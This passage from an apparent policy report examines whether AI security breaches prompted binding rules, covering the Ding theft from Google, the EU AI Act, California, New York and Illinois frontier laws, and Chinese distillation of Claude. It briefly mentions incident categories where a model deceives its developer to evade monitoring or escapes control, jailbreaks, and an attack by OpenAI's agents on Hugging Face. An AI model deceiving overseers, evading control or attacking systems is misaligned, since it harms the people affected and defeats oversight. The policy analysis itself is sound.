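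But the officials who chose the government's response saw the case as an insider's theft from a leading AI company to benefit the Chinese state. The Justice Department maintained this view from February 2025, when prosecutors added the espionage counts. After the verdict, John Eisenberg, the head of its national security division, said that Ding had put American technological leadership at risk. The case therefore tests the expectation better than the forum breach does, since OpenAI thought its hacker was a private individual and did not disclose the breach. In Ding's case, the government had a named thief, a link to China and an official finding of espionage that stood for almost seven months.

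The government still had little reason to treat the case as an emergency. By the time of the indictment, Google had cut off Ding's access and the FBI had taken his passport. There was no sign that a rival had the files, let alone a model it could run.

### Why a prosecution is not a mandate

A security mandate would have applied to Google before the theft, and might have required it to limit who could open chip designs, block uploads to personal accounts or vet staff with access to its most valuable secrets. A prosecution starts after the theft, and any punishment falls on the person who took the files. Google is the victim under trade secret law, and Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) notes that prosecutors did not charge the company.

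Prosecutions could still improve security indirectly by deterring other insiders, but Google's history isn't encouraging. In 2020 Anthony Levandowski, a former engineer in its self-driving car project, was sentenced to 18 months for stealing a trade secret. The judge called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen, according to the Justice Department. Less than two years later, Ding began copying Google's files. One failure doesn't show that deterrence never works, because nobody counts the employees who were deterred. But the threat of an American prison is likely to matter least to the thieves in the scenarios, who have a foreign state's support and somewhere to go after the theft.

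Trade secret law gives companies one incentive to protect their information. If a company has not taken reasonable measures to keep information secret, the information is not legally a trade secret, and taking it is not trade secret theft. A company that falls short loses a legal remedy but faces no penalty, and the standard does not seem to be high. Ding's lawyers relied heavily on this requirement, pointing to the 160,000 people with access and to what they called an incoherent system of confidentiality labels, but the jury convicted him in about three hours.

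Under the same test, prosecutors had to show that Google's protection of its secrets was reasonable, while the defence had an incentive to expose its weaknesses. A regulator investigating the breach would have wanted to expose the same weaknesses. By choosing to prosecute, the government therefore committed itself to defending Google's security, even though an employee had taken the company's chip designs.

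Treating the company as a victim has some merit, though. Google could expect help from the FBI and called it within days. A company that expected a fine for poor security might hesitate to call, unless the law also required it to report the theft.

None of the four officials quoted in the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict proposed a rule on insider access or staff vetting. They promised to punish theft and keep working with private companies, and one called Google's partnership "critical". About three months later, Helen Toner suggested that the Senate consider removing legal obstacles to vetting, which would let labs check their staff more thoroughly but not require them to.

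The government was also already set up to prosecute such a case. In February 2023, ten months before Google became suspicious of Ding, the Justice and Commerce departments had created a Disruptive Technology Strike Force to combat illegal exports of sensitive technology (Adams and Brown, 2026, *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*). The Biden administration had ended the China Initiative, a programme of espionage cases, in 2022, after rights groups criticised its mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. But the administration still wanted to pursue Chinese economic espionage, and The Wire China describes Ding's case as just what the Justice Department was looking for.

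That history may also have made officials wary of compulsory vetting, which would face similar complaints if it singled out employees with ties to China. Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

### Sanctions on the Chinese firms

The theft eventually led to a binding measure against parties other than Ding. On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, its seed investor MiraclePlus, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in the five or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected, saying the country's progress in AI had nothing to do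 with stolen secrets.

The sanctions came two months after Chhabria's ruling, which did not bar them. They are based on US Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which covers foreign persons who engage in significant theft of Americans' trade secrets, whether or not a foreign government would benefit.

Of the government's actions in the Ding case, the sanctions come closest to passing the four tests. They are binding, and the State Department cited the theft as its reason. But the power to impose them was not new. The act became law on January 5, 2023, almost a year before Google suspected Ding, and the State Department had first used it in February 2026 against a Russian broker and his companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions also fail the fourth test outright,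 because banning investment in a Beijing incubator does not make a California lab more secure.

### The xAI lawsuit

A lab can also sue an insider itself. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, in federal court in California, accusing him of copying confidential files, including material on its Grok chatbot, before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The alleged beneficiary was an American competitor, so the case lacked the link to China that made Ding's a national security matter.

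In a civil case, the company decides whether to sue and what to ask for, and it can settle confidentially. A court can order an engineer to return files, stay away from certain work or pay damages. Such an order can protect the secrets in dispute, but it sets no security standard for the company that lost them or for any other lab.

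## Binding security rules that no breach prompted

Legislators and regulators adopted several binding security rules for AI developers between 2023 and 2026, none of which appears to have been a response to a breach. The European Union now requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish their security practices and follow them. The US federal government made developers report on their security for about a year, then dropped the requirement.

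### The leak of Meta's LLaMA

When officials began drafting the first of these rules in 2023, the public knew of one leak of model weights from a leading company. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan, and copies spread faster than Meta could have them taken down. Meta had already sent the weights to many outsiders, so nobody had to break into the company to get them.

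In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They mostly wanted to know how Meta had weighed the risk that people would use the model for fraud, malware or harassment. Like the senators' letter to OpenAI a year later, the letter was a request for information and imposed no requirements. The following month Meta published the weights of its next model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, which makes it hard to treat the earlier leak as a security emergency.

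The LLaMA leak is still the early breach most likely to have influenced the first rules. The break-in at OpenAI's forum was secret until July 2024, and prosecutors did not charge Linwei Ding until March 2024.

### The federal reporting duty

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Companies had to describe their training plans, including the physical and digital protections around training, state who held the model weights and how they protected them, and provide safety test results. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that the states later adopted, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

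The order bound companies because Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, and in January 2024 the White House said it had used the act to compel reports. But the order only required companies to report, and its text names no company or breach.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly. Companies planning a large training run within six months would notify the department and then answer its questions, including any about security. The department was carrying out an order issued the previous year, before the OpenAI breach became public in July 2024. Its stated reason was that the government expected the defence industry to rely on these models and wanted to know whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them.

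The Biden administration went further in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its AI diffusion rule mainly limited exports of AI chips, but it also put the weights of the most advanced closed models (those with unpublished weights) under export control for the first time. Companies would need a licence to send such weights to most countries and would have to meet security conditions to store them abroad. This was the nearest the federal government came to a security mandate, but it applied only when weights left the country. A lab that kept its weights on American servers would not have had to protect them any better. The White House justified the rule by citing the danger that adversaries would use advanced AI for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Its summary of the rule did not mention a theft from a lab.

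President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the notes to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*. Three days later he ordered officials to identify actions taken under Biden's order that might obstruct American "global AI dominance", and to suspend, revise or rescind them. The Commerce Department never finalised its reporting proposal. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, arguing that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries.

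In February 2025, between these two withdrawals, the Justice Department added the espionage counts against Ding. The same administration was alleging in court that an insider had stolen AI secrets to benefit China while it removed the only federal rules on how labs protect their models. If the strong claim is right and breaches produce security rules, a publicly known theft should at least make existing rules harder to repeal, but there is no sign that Ding's case had that effect.

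### Security terms for defence contractors

Congress returned to the subject in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Department of Defense to develop a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI it buys. The framework must cover insider threats, tampering and theft, among other risks, and the department is supposed to apply it to contractors through its procurement rules. The stated purpose is to reduce the department's risks from using AI.

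The section is an instruction to the department and binds a lab only after the department puts the standards into its procurement rules or a contract. Even then, a lab could avoid the standards by not selling to the military. It is uncertain whether any contractor was bound by December 2026.

This is nonetheless the closest real counterpart to the government's first move in *AI 2027*, where the President adds security terms to OpenBrain's defence contract before anyone has stolen anything. The real process is much slower. OpenBrain gets its new terms within weeks of showing officials a dangerous model, whereas the Department of Defense must first write a framework and then take it through procurement.

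### Europe's cybersecurity duty

The EU has gone furthest. Article 55(1)(d) of its AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It applies to any company that places such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

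This is a full security mandate. It has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In June 2026 EU governments approved a delay to a different part of the act, the rules for high-risk AI systems.

"Adequate" is a vague standard, and by December 2026 the Commission had been able to fine companies for only four months, so companies have little guidance beyond the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

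Under the security part of that chapter, a company first sets a goal that names the attackers it means to keep out. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. It then adopts matching measures, such as keeping a register of every place the weights are stored, encrypting the weights, and preventing staff from copying them to unmanaged devices. The attackers that every company must include are roughly those of RAND's SL3, which an earlier draft of the code had used as the minimum. The goal must cover a foreign intelligence service only if the company expects one to attack, though it would be odd for a frontier lab to claim in 2026 that it expects no such attack.

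Gardhouse and her co-authors describe the code's cybersecurity measures as extensive. They also warn that the act gives providers a lot of discretion and industry a large role in setting standards, which could weaken the limits on AI agents. The same worry applies to security, because a company that chooses its own security goal partly controls how hard that goal is to meet.

The chronology mostly rules out a breach as the cause of the AI Act's security rules. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, when the LLaMA leak was the only early breach the public knew about. Under the act's preamble, providers should consider accidental leakage, unauthorised releases and model theft, and the first two fit what happened to LLaMA quite well. But the preamble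 doesn't mention LLaMA, and a careful drafter could have listed those risks without an example in mind.

### A security mandate that California's governor vetoed

California nearly adopted its own security mandate in 2024. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February, would have required developers of the largest models to protect them with reasonable cybersecurity that took account of sophisticated attackers, and to be able to shut them down. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

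Newsom's veto is probably the best natural test of the strong claim in these years. The New York Times had reported the OpenAI breach twelve weeks earlier, and twelve days before the veto William Saunders had told the US Senate that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4. A finished bill requiring better security was on the governor's desk in the state where OpenAI is based, so even a lesser breach like this one could have led to a mandate if it had moved him to sign. But the bill contained much more than security, and its opponents mostly attacked the other parts, so the veto doesn't show that Newsom considered the breach and dismissed it.

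*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of Wiener's next bill, quotes Newsom's reasons. He agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected that the earlier bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

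### The duty to describe protections for weights

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after the veto. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). In December 2026, it was still the only one of the three state laws in force.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law reproduced in full in AGORA's archive of AI laws, applies mainly to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The seventh of the ten subjects the framework must cover is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or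 outsiders.

The law sets no minimum level of protection, so how much it requires depends on what the company writes in its framework. The committee's July analysis calls the bill "light-touch". But once a company has published its framework, it must follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company also may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. The law therefore requires more than reporting, but it is weaker than a European-style security mandate because the lab picks the standard.

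SB 53 does not appear to forbid a framework that leaves sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers out of scope, a gap that Anthropic admitted to in August 2026. Promising to stop such attackers would be riskier for the company, because the promise would become enforceable. The law does put some pressure on developers not to weaken their frameworks. A developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so customers and journalists could notice. However, it can redact details that would endanger its cybersecurity or trade secrets.

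New York and Illinois followed California closely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom had called his state's law a blueprint for others, and both states require frameworks with the same clause on unreleased weights. They differ from California mainly in enforcement:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
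| Framework duty starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The Illinois audits could be the most useful addition because they will let an outsider find out whether the promised protections for the weights exist. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an independent auditor with access to the unredacted framework will check whether the company has complied with it, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report. However, the auditor can't fail a company for promising too little in its framework.

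New York's law could become stricter without new legislation because it gives the state's financial regulator broad rulemaking powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Federal law could also override all three. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

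### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The three laws also require developers to tell the state about "critical safety incidents", which they define in the same words. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
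3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

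California requires a report to give only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from public records laws, though the state will publish anonymised totals. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

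### A theft that nobody has to report

Only the first kind of incident was written to cover stolen weights, and it applies only if someone is hurt. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the complete weights of a frontier model from a San Francisco lab on March 1, 2027, and the lab discovers the theft on March 10. The thieves are studying the copy abroad, and nobody has been injured.

The theft is plainly an unauthorised copying of weights, but it has not resulted in death or bodily injury, so it is not an incident of the first kind. For the same reason, it is not an incident of the third kind, even if a stolen copy counts as a model out of its developer's control. It is not an incident of the fourth kind because the model deceived nobody.

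The second kind is less obvious. The weights might be worth more than $1 billion, and the laws count intangible property. But the loss has to come from something the model did, such as a cyberattack of its own, and here human spies stole the weights. The laws also exclude any fall in the value of the company's shares. A lawyer for the state might argue that a stolen model has "evaded" its developer's control, but that reading is strained when somebody else copied the file.

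The lab would therefore have no duty to report the theft as a critical safety incident in any of the three states. The 24-hour rule would not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk. If the thieves used the model in a June attack on a hospital and patients were hurt, the theft would then qualify, and the lab would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it in California. But the lab would first have to learn that its stolen model was involved, which the attackers would have good reason to hide.

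This hypothetical is essentially the theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. The theft is supposed to set off a government crackdown, but American state law lets a lab keep such a breach from the state government.

The version of SB 53 that the Assembly committee analysed in July 2025 counted any unauthorised access to the weights, or any copying of them, as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was injured. By September, legislators had added the injury condition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns" and describes it as limiting critical safety incidents to those that "actually result in harm". Other changes on the list cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed compulsory audits. The Silicon Valley Leadership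 Group and the Chamber of Progress were among the bill's opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless amended, and Anthropic supported it.

New York weakened its law in a similar way, after the governor had signed it. The original act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required developers to report the theft, accidental release or "escape" of weights within 72 hours if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft of a frontier model by a hostile state would very likely have met that test. The act also required developers to adopt reasonable cybersecurity protections to reduce the risk of unauthorised access leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors", and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It came much closer to a security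 mandate than any current American state law does. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after the legislature had agreed to changes, because she thought it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* then replaced the original article with a close copy of California's law.

The results for the San Francisco theft, if each text had applied to it, are as follows:

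| Text | Must the lab report a theft with no injury? |
|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Yes, within 15 days |
| SB 53 as enacted | No |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Yes, within 72 hours, if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act as amended | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, within five days, for companies that signed the safety and security chapter |

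The last row comes from the code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents, one of which covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the exfiltration of a model. A San Francisco lab that sells its model in Europe could have to report a theft to the EU that it doesn't have to report to California.

There is a reasonable case for the narrower American wording, because "unauthorized access" to weights could cover an employee who opened the wrong folder, and a state office that received hundreds of such reports might miss a serious one. But legislators could have excluded trivial access instead, as New York's original test of increased risk roughly did. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that model theft should be reportable even without harm, because a report should give the government information it does not already have, and mass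 casualties would be public knowledge anyway. They add that even the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was arguably not reportable under these laws.

The state might still learn of an injury-free theft from an employee. SB 53 protects employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law. To decide which employees qualify, the act defines these incidents more broadly, including thefts of weights that cause only property loss. If the San Francisco theft succeeded because the lab had ignored its own published framework, a member of its security team could report that violation, and the attorney general could sue. No such law protected the two people who told the Times about the forum breach. But reporting under SB 53 depends on an employee's willingness to come forward, and if the lab had fully followed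 a weak framework, there might be no violation to report.

### The reasons legislators gave

The stated reasons for the state laws don't mention the OpenAI breach, Ding's theft from Google or the LLaMA leak. SB 53 begins with sixteen findings that explain why the legislature is acting, and none mentions a breach. The legislature found that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. It also found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough to protect the public, and concluded that reporting should be mandatory. The last four of New York's ten findings cover the same topics and don't mention a breach either. Illinois's act goes straight from its title to its definitions, without findings.

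The sponsors' statements are similar. The Illinois sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The New York State Senate's announcement of its state's law, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, lists cybersecurity "to prevent model theft" among developers' duties, but it presents theft as a possibility and cites no actual case. These legislators, like Newsom in his veto message, argued for acting before a disaster, whereas in the scenarios governments act after one.

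Legislators don't always disclose their motives, and some had surely read about the OpenAI breach, so the content of the laws is better evidence than the legislators' silence. Legislators responding to a scandal normally write a law that would have covered it, but these laws would not have covered any of the three episodes. Neither the hacker at OpenAI nor Ding took model weights. LLaMA's weights did leak, but Meta had trained the largest version with less than a hundredth of the computing power required for a model to count as "frontier" under the laws, and the leak injured nobody as far as is known. Even the stricter drafts in California and New York would not have covered the OpenAI breach or the Ding case, because they also dealt with models and their weights.

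The clause on protecting weights goes back to the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which covered unreleased weights. Biden's order made developers report on how they protected weights, and SB 53 then turned the companies' practice of publishing frameworks into a legal duty, using the order's computing threshold. New York and Illinois copied California. Officials built on an earlier text at each step. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the outcome as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. Illinois's governor signed its version in July 2026, after the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview earlier that year, but the law kept the definition of a reportable incident that California had settled on in September 2025.

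The weaker claim, that growing capability and rivalry with China lead governments to intervene with or without a breach, fits this evidence better, but only partly. Worries about what AI might soon be able to do are prominent in the findings, and they were enough to produce binding rules in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. But China does not appear in California's findings, and the US federal government, which the scenarios are about, dropped its rules on lab security in 2025 while models were becoming more capable.

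## Copying models through their outputs

The American state laws protect a model's weights, but a competitor can copy some of the model's abilities without the weights by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers. In January 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this, and by September 2026 three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies. As in the scenarios, the beneficiaries are Chinese, the US government has publicly blamed them, and a frontier lab has asked policymakers to act.

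### How distillation works

Researchers call the copied model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. In the method that Google researchers described in 2015, training adjusts the student's weights until the probability it gives to every possible answer is close to the teacher's. The student learns more this way than from the right answer alone, because it also learns which wrong answers the teacher rates as more likely than others.

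Customers of a commercial model usually get only text, so copying through a paid service is cruder. The distiller sends the teacher a large set of tasks, throws out the bad answers and trains the student to produce the rest. The distiller can also have the teacher score the student's attempts and use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

Distilling a model may not require much data. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model, and that they gained much of R1's skill at mathematics and coding.

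Even so, the student learns mainly the skills that the distiller asked about, and the lab can cut off the supply of answers. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once and keeps it, whereas a distiller has to start again whenever the lab releases a better model.

### The accusations

OpenAI made its first accusation in late January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but gave no figures. Bloomberg reported at the time that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024.

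Anthropic was much more specific a year later. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other models' answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
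| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents that use tools and computers, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek, the best-known suspect, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, but it sometimes asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces the kind of material a student model needs to learn to reason.

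Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. The figures average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach, so no single account had to look suspicious. Anthropic says the revealing sign was tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

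Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic has not published its logs. The company also has a stake in the conclusion, as it supports export controls on AI chips. In the same post, it argued that Chinese labs' fast progress does not show that the controls have failed, since much of that progress depends on American models.

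The government later backed the central accusation. In a joint advisory on distillation in September, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that the six companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. The advisory listed which model each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

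The agencies also said the companies avoided being cut off by spreading requests over several cloud providers and resellers, switching automatically to another route when a lab blocked one, sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and testing the answers for signs that a lab had tampered with them.

The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, not a supplement to it. There is some reason to doubt this. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, thousands of times more than a few billion, so outputs from American models can't have supplied most of such a model's training data. But the later stages of training, where a model learns to reason and use tools, need far less data, and a few billion well-chosen tokens could matter a great deal there.

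China's government rejects the accusations. Its embassy called an earlier White House version of them "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. DeepSeek responded to the 2025 suspicions that September, when Nature published its R1 paper. The company said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though the underlying model had been trained on web pages that may have contained AI-written text. That response came before Anthropic's account and doesn't address it.

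### Theft, attack or ordinary practice

Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and notes that labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. The agencies say much the same, but both they and Anthropic object to a competitor doing it covertly and at scale.

Anthropic calls this an attack partly because the labs used false accounts and evaded a regional ban, and partly because of the consequences. A student model is unlikely to inherit the safeguards that stop the teacher from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone can use the model's abilities without those safeguards. Distillation also saves a rival much of the cost and time of research, and that saving is a large part of what makes weights worth stealing.

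The opposing view is that the Chinese labs broke a contract but did not break into anything. They sent questions to a service built to answer them and received answers. Someone paid for at least part of the access, since the agencies describe bulk purchases of subscriptions. Fortune (2026), reporting on Anthropic's post, raised the problem of where "industry standard practice begins". American labs are also poorly placed to complain, because they trained their own models on large amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Fortune reports that Anthropic alleged a violation of "corporate law", but in the post itself Anthropic alleges only violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

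These campaigns count as disclosed breaches because they involved unauthorised use of a model. Anthropic had barred companies in China from using Claude, and three of them allegedly used it millions of times by pretending to be someone else. The contract view is right about the training itself. If a company bought access honestly and trained a rival model on the answers, it would be breaking the seller's terms, and it would be odd to call that a security failure.

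### A memo, an advisory and a bill

The White House took up the accusations on April 23, 2026, in a memo by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. He wrote that they also used jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese companies earlier in the year, and that President Trump was about to visit Beijing.

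In the memo, the government promised to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate their defences. The September advisory recommended ways to reduce the effect of distillation. Both documents explicitly address distillation, but neither is binding.

In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would have the government identify foreign companies that extract features of closed American models, and would allow it to sanction them. The bill does not appear to have become law by December. A new power might be useful because the act that the State Department used in the Ding case covers the theft of trade secrets, and it is doubtful that an answer a lab sends to a customer is a secret.

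### The November 2026 chip rule

The strongest binding measure of the period against Chinese AI developers concerned chips. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent chips located in other countries and use them over the internet. The Commerce Department's export control bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

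A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrowed that gap. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

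The rule would hinder distillation somewhat. Anthropic had argued in February that large-scale extraction needs advanced chips, so restricting chips limits it. This argument is most plausible for training a model on Claude's answers, since Claude generates those answers on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. But training on a few hundred thousand examples takes far less computing power than building a frontier model from scratch, so a limit on chips hurts a lab's own research at least as much as its copying.

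The officials behind the rule gave a different reason for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the department wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and does not mention distillation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, did not mention it either when he praised the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He spoke of export control loopholes that China had exploited for years, although his committee had taken testimony about distillation.

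If a scandal hastened the rule, it was probably a different one. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. Morrison Foerster also cites worldwide attention to the diversion of chips to China as background to the rule. But Wiley describes the rule as "long-awaited", so any scandal more likely hastened it than caused it.

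The same rule also formally removed the export control on model weights, two months after the security agencies warned that Chinese companies were copying American models. The Commerce Department had already declined to enforce the control, which was part of President Biden's AI diffusion rule.

| Measure | Cites distillation? | On whom it places duties |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo, April 2026 | Yes | Nobody outside government |
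| House bill, April 2026 | Yes | Foreign companies that copy models, if it passes |
| Security agencies' advisory, September 2026 | Yes | Nobody |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | Not in the official announcement | Chip exporters and data centres |

### No duty to check customers

None of these measures requires an American lab to verify who its customers are, look for distillation campaigns or report the ones it finds. The state laws don't require this either. A distillation campaign doesn't copy weights or injure anyone, so on the usual reading it is not a critical safety incident. The frameworks that developers must publish have to cover the security of unreleased weights, but not what customers do with a released model.

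The labs acted on their own. Anthropic built software to detect patterns of copying campaigns, shared technical clues with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities, and tightened its checks on educational, research and start-up accounts, which the resellers had exploited most often. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described an aggressive clampdown by American AI companies and the government.

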